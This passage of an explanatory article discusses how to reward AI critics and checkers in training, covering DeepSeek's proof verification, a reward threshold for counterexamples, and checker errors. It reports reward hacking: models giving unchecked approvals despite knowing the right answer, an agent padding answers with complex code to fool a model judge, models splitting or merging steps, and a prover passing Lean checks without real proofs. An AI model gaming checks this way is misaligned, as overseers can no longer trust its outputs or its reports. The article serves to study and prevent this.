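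A very long search can still be good evidence. For the hardest problems, DeepSeek's system kept revising its proofs until one passed 64 separate analyses or the system reached its limit of 16 rounds. Experts scored its solutions to the 2024 Putnam competition at 118 out of 120. But the same model wrote and checked the proofs, so the result might not carry over to problems where it consistently misses errors.

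Searches like this take a lot of compute. DeepSeek's system started with 64 proofs of each problem and analysed each proof 64 times, which is 4,096 analyses per problem before it revised anything. Progressive checking can reduce the compute needed. Huang and colleagues used Gemini 3 Pro to write and revise solutions to the six problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The solutions scored 17 marks out of 42 with twelve whole-proof readings per round, and 22 with progressive checking, which used about a quarter fewer tokens (the units of text that models process). With only six problems, the difference in marks could easily be chance.

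### How much to pay for a counterexample

A reward for counterexamples also has to compete with whatever the critic earns for approving an answer. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) gave small models a reward b for calling a program correct, whether or not it was. A model that called the program buggy earned r if its counterexample worked and nothing otherwise.

If a model's counterexamples to buggy programs work with probability p, trying one earns p × r on average. Calling the program correct always earns b. Trying should therefore pay better when

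p × r > b

One model's counterexamples worked 73.5% of the time before this training. If calling a program correct earned 0.5, a working counterexample would have to earn more than 0.68. Across the study's programming, logic and arithmetic tasks, many models ended up almost always giving the unchecked answer when the reward was too low, but none did when their starting success rate satisfied this condition. In one set of logic puzzles, the researchers could still read the right answer from such a model's internal activity, so the model hadn't lost the ability to tell which answer was right.

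Too large a reward also caused harm. When p × r was three times b, two programming models labeled about half of the correct programs buggy, although no counterexample to those programs could work. Training on buggy programs had made the models more likely to output "buggy" in general. This didn't happen when p × r was twice b.

Bottman and Oblomkov also compared a real check with a lottery that rewarded counterexamples at random, at the same average rate. In one set of logic puzzles, with p × r slightly below b, all four models trained with the lottery almost stopped giving the answer that needed evidence. All four trained with the real check recovered, because better evidence brought them more reward.

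### Trivial flaws, unreadable answers and faulty checkers

Rewarding all valid flaws equally would encourage the trivial complaints described earlier. Suppose a critic has a 95% chance of proving a spelling mistake and a 30% chance of proving a serious error. If both earn 1 point, looking for spelling mistakes has about three times the expected reward. Lowering the reward for a spelling mistake to 0.1 makes looking for the serious error the better choice. DeepSeek's second model helps here by checking whether the reported flaws justify the score.

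In writing tasks, where flaws can't be checked mechanically, *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) describes rewarding a critic based on a judge's assessment of whether the critique names a real weakness, whether the writer acts on it and whether the text improves. This discourages irrelevant complaints, but the judge is again a model, and the critic might learn to exploit its errors.

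The system that writes the answers also adapts to the critic. *Gaia2* (2026) describes an agent that, during training, began to put increasingly complex code into its answers, which a model judge wrongly accepted. A style check solved the problem. *ScalePRM* (2025) reports that some models split simple steps into many when the reward depended on the share of correct steps, while others merged a whole solution into a single step. A critic that has to produce a witness is vulnerable too, because it can't point to a flaw in an answer it can't follow. Developers can reduce the incentive to write such answers by rejecting those that are needlessly hard to read.

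DeepSeek tried to reward the answering model for reporting flaws in its own proofs. The model wrote a proof and then assessed it. The quality of the proof counted for 76% of the reward and the accuracy of the assessment for 24%. A model that wrote a worthless proof could earn 0.24 by explaining what was wrong with it, but nothing by calling it correct. However, the critic scored the proof. If the critic missed a serious flaw, a model that reported the flaw would earn less than one that claimed the proof was perfect.

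Even strict checkers can have loopholes. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026) trained a model to write formal proofs, and the model's success rate jumped suddenly after about 80 steps. The model had found ways to pass the Lean-based check without properly proving the theorems. Adding a stricter inspection of the proofs largely stopped the cheating.

Researchers disagree about how much checker errors matter in training. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) argues that training tolerates mistaken rewards well, but doesn't examine which kinds of mistake cause which results. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) separates random errors from systematic ones. Earlier work had found that errors only slow training. In this paper's experiments on arithmetic problems, systematic errors could ruin training completely, even when the checker accepted very few wrong answers at the start. A model can learn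 to repeat an error that the checker always accepts, but it can't learn a consistent pattern from random mistakes.

Developers may not notice this from the training results, because the reward keeps rising. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) proves, for a simplified model of training, that even the complete training record does not help detect wrong answers that the checker accepts. Developers need a separate check, such as having experts regularly examine a random sample of upheld witnesses and approved answers.
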